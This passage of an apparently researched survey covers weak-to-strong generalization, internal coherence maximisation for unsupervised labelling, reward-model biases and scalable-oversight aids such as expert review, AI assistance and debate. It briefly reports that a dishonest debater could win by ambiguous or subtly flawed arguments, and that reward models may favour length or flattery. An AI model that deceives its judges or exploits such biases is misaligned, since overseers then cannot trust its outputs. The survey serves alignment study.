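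Adding a loss term that reinforced the student's own predictions raised recovery on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% when the student and supervisor differed most in size. Training a chain of progressively larger models, each on the previous one's labels, helped with chess puzzles but not with reward models. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student's gains that fit these results. The limits depend on how accurate and well calibrated the supervisor is and on how far the student overfits the supervisor's labels.

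Burns and colleagues also found that students improved on their supervisors more when the supervisors' errors were hard to imitate. A preference for longer responses is very easy to imitate. They warn that real human errors may be easier to imitate than a small model's errors, because future models will have learned a lot about how people behave.

### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use no outside labels at all. Their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), searches for a set of labels that fit together according to a pretrained language model. It gives a set of labels the score

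α × Σ log P(label | its example and all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions,

where α sets the balance between the two parts. For comparisons, preferring A to B contradicts preferring B to A. The search starts from about eight random labels. At each step the program picks an example, gives it the label that the model finds most probable and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score improves, and occasionally even if it does not, so that an early mistake does not trap the search.

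On comparisons from the Alpaca dataset, a reward model trained on ICM's labels beat one trained on crowdworkers' labels. The researchers also used ICM to train a reward model for an assistant based on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched one trained with production-quality human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding. These tests can't rule out shared bias, because the correct answers for Alpaca were majority votes of four people and another Anthropic reward model graded the assistants.

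ICM can find only a concept that the language model already associates with the task. When Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, but asked only which poem was better, ICM did no better than guessing. A bias, by contrast, may be a wrong concept that the model recognises easily. Labels that follow the rule "the longer response is better" never contradict one another, and a model that has seen a few of them can predict the rest, so ICM could score them very highly.

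*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) closely parallels the argument about simplicity. It shows that maximising coherence amounts to choosing the shortest description, where a pretrained language model defines which descriptions are short. The model learned from human writing, which contains many judgments about what is good or mistaken, so it may supply some of the normative assumptions that an ordinary programming language lacks, along with the writers' shared biases.

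Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested methods of this kind on harder data, using a method related to ICM that takes less compute. In one test, political statements differed in truth and political leaning. Most methods sorted the statements by leaning even when prompted to judge truth. Performance also fell when nearly all training examples had the same correct label, or when some questions had no objective answer. Combining several unsupervised predictors, or adding labelled examples from an easier task, only partly helped. The tests used true and false statements instead of preferences, but a reward model could easily sort responses by length or flattery in the same way.

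### Where better verdicts can come from

In its treatment of systematic human error, *Cognitive Science*, a page of the UK government's AI Security Institute research agenda, assumes that each output has a real quality that someone could know in principle, even if the people judging it cannot see it yet. It also assumes that the model knows more about the task than they do. The first assumption suits a program that either works or fails, but it does not settle disagreements between people who want different things. In those cases, the developer still has to choose a standard.

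A second page, AISI's *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation*, suggests modelling flaws in human judgment as missing information or as too little time to work out the answer. On either account, improving the verdicts requires changing what the judges can see or work out. The page also proposes extending consistency training to reward models where human labels are expensive.

Annotators might catch more errors if they had more time. When Hosking and colleagues checked responses themselves, they found factual errors that crowdworkers had missed. But the researchers also differed from the crowdworkers in training and motivation, so the comparison doesn't show how much extra time helped. AISI lists as an open question whether longer reflection helps enough to make up for having fewer labels.

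Experts can recognise flaws that other people lack the knowledge to see. Yet the two experts in MultiPref disagreed on half of all comparisons, so expertise alone does not produce a single correct verdict. In the CUDA example, even an expert would need access to the computer as well as the log. Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few expensive judgments based on full information with many cheap ones based on partial information.

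Later outcomes can reveal some errors. A failed installation, for example, becomes obvious when somebody tries to use the software. In Frankel and colleagues' experiment with school mathematics, accuracy rose when more prompts had final answers that had been checked. For other tasks, outcomes arrive slowly. Nobody can fully judge advice on designing an experiment until someone has run the experiment. Outcomes can also mislead, since bad advice sometimes turns out well by luck.

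**AI assistance.** Liu and colleagues' annotators produced much more useful labels when they had search engines and language models, but the experiment did not separate the effects of the two. CriticGPT found bugs that people had missed. But assistance helps only if people use it well, and AISI asks whether they tend to ignore it or follow it too readily. In a debate, two copies of a model argue before a human judge. Earlier OpenAI experiments found that a dishonest side could win with ambiguous language or with arguments whose flaws were hard to find. An assistant trained on the judges' verdicts may also have learned to overlook the same flaws they do, and a developer can test for this by inserting flaws that the judges are known to miss.
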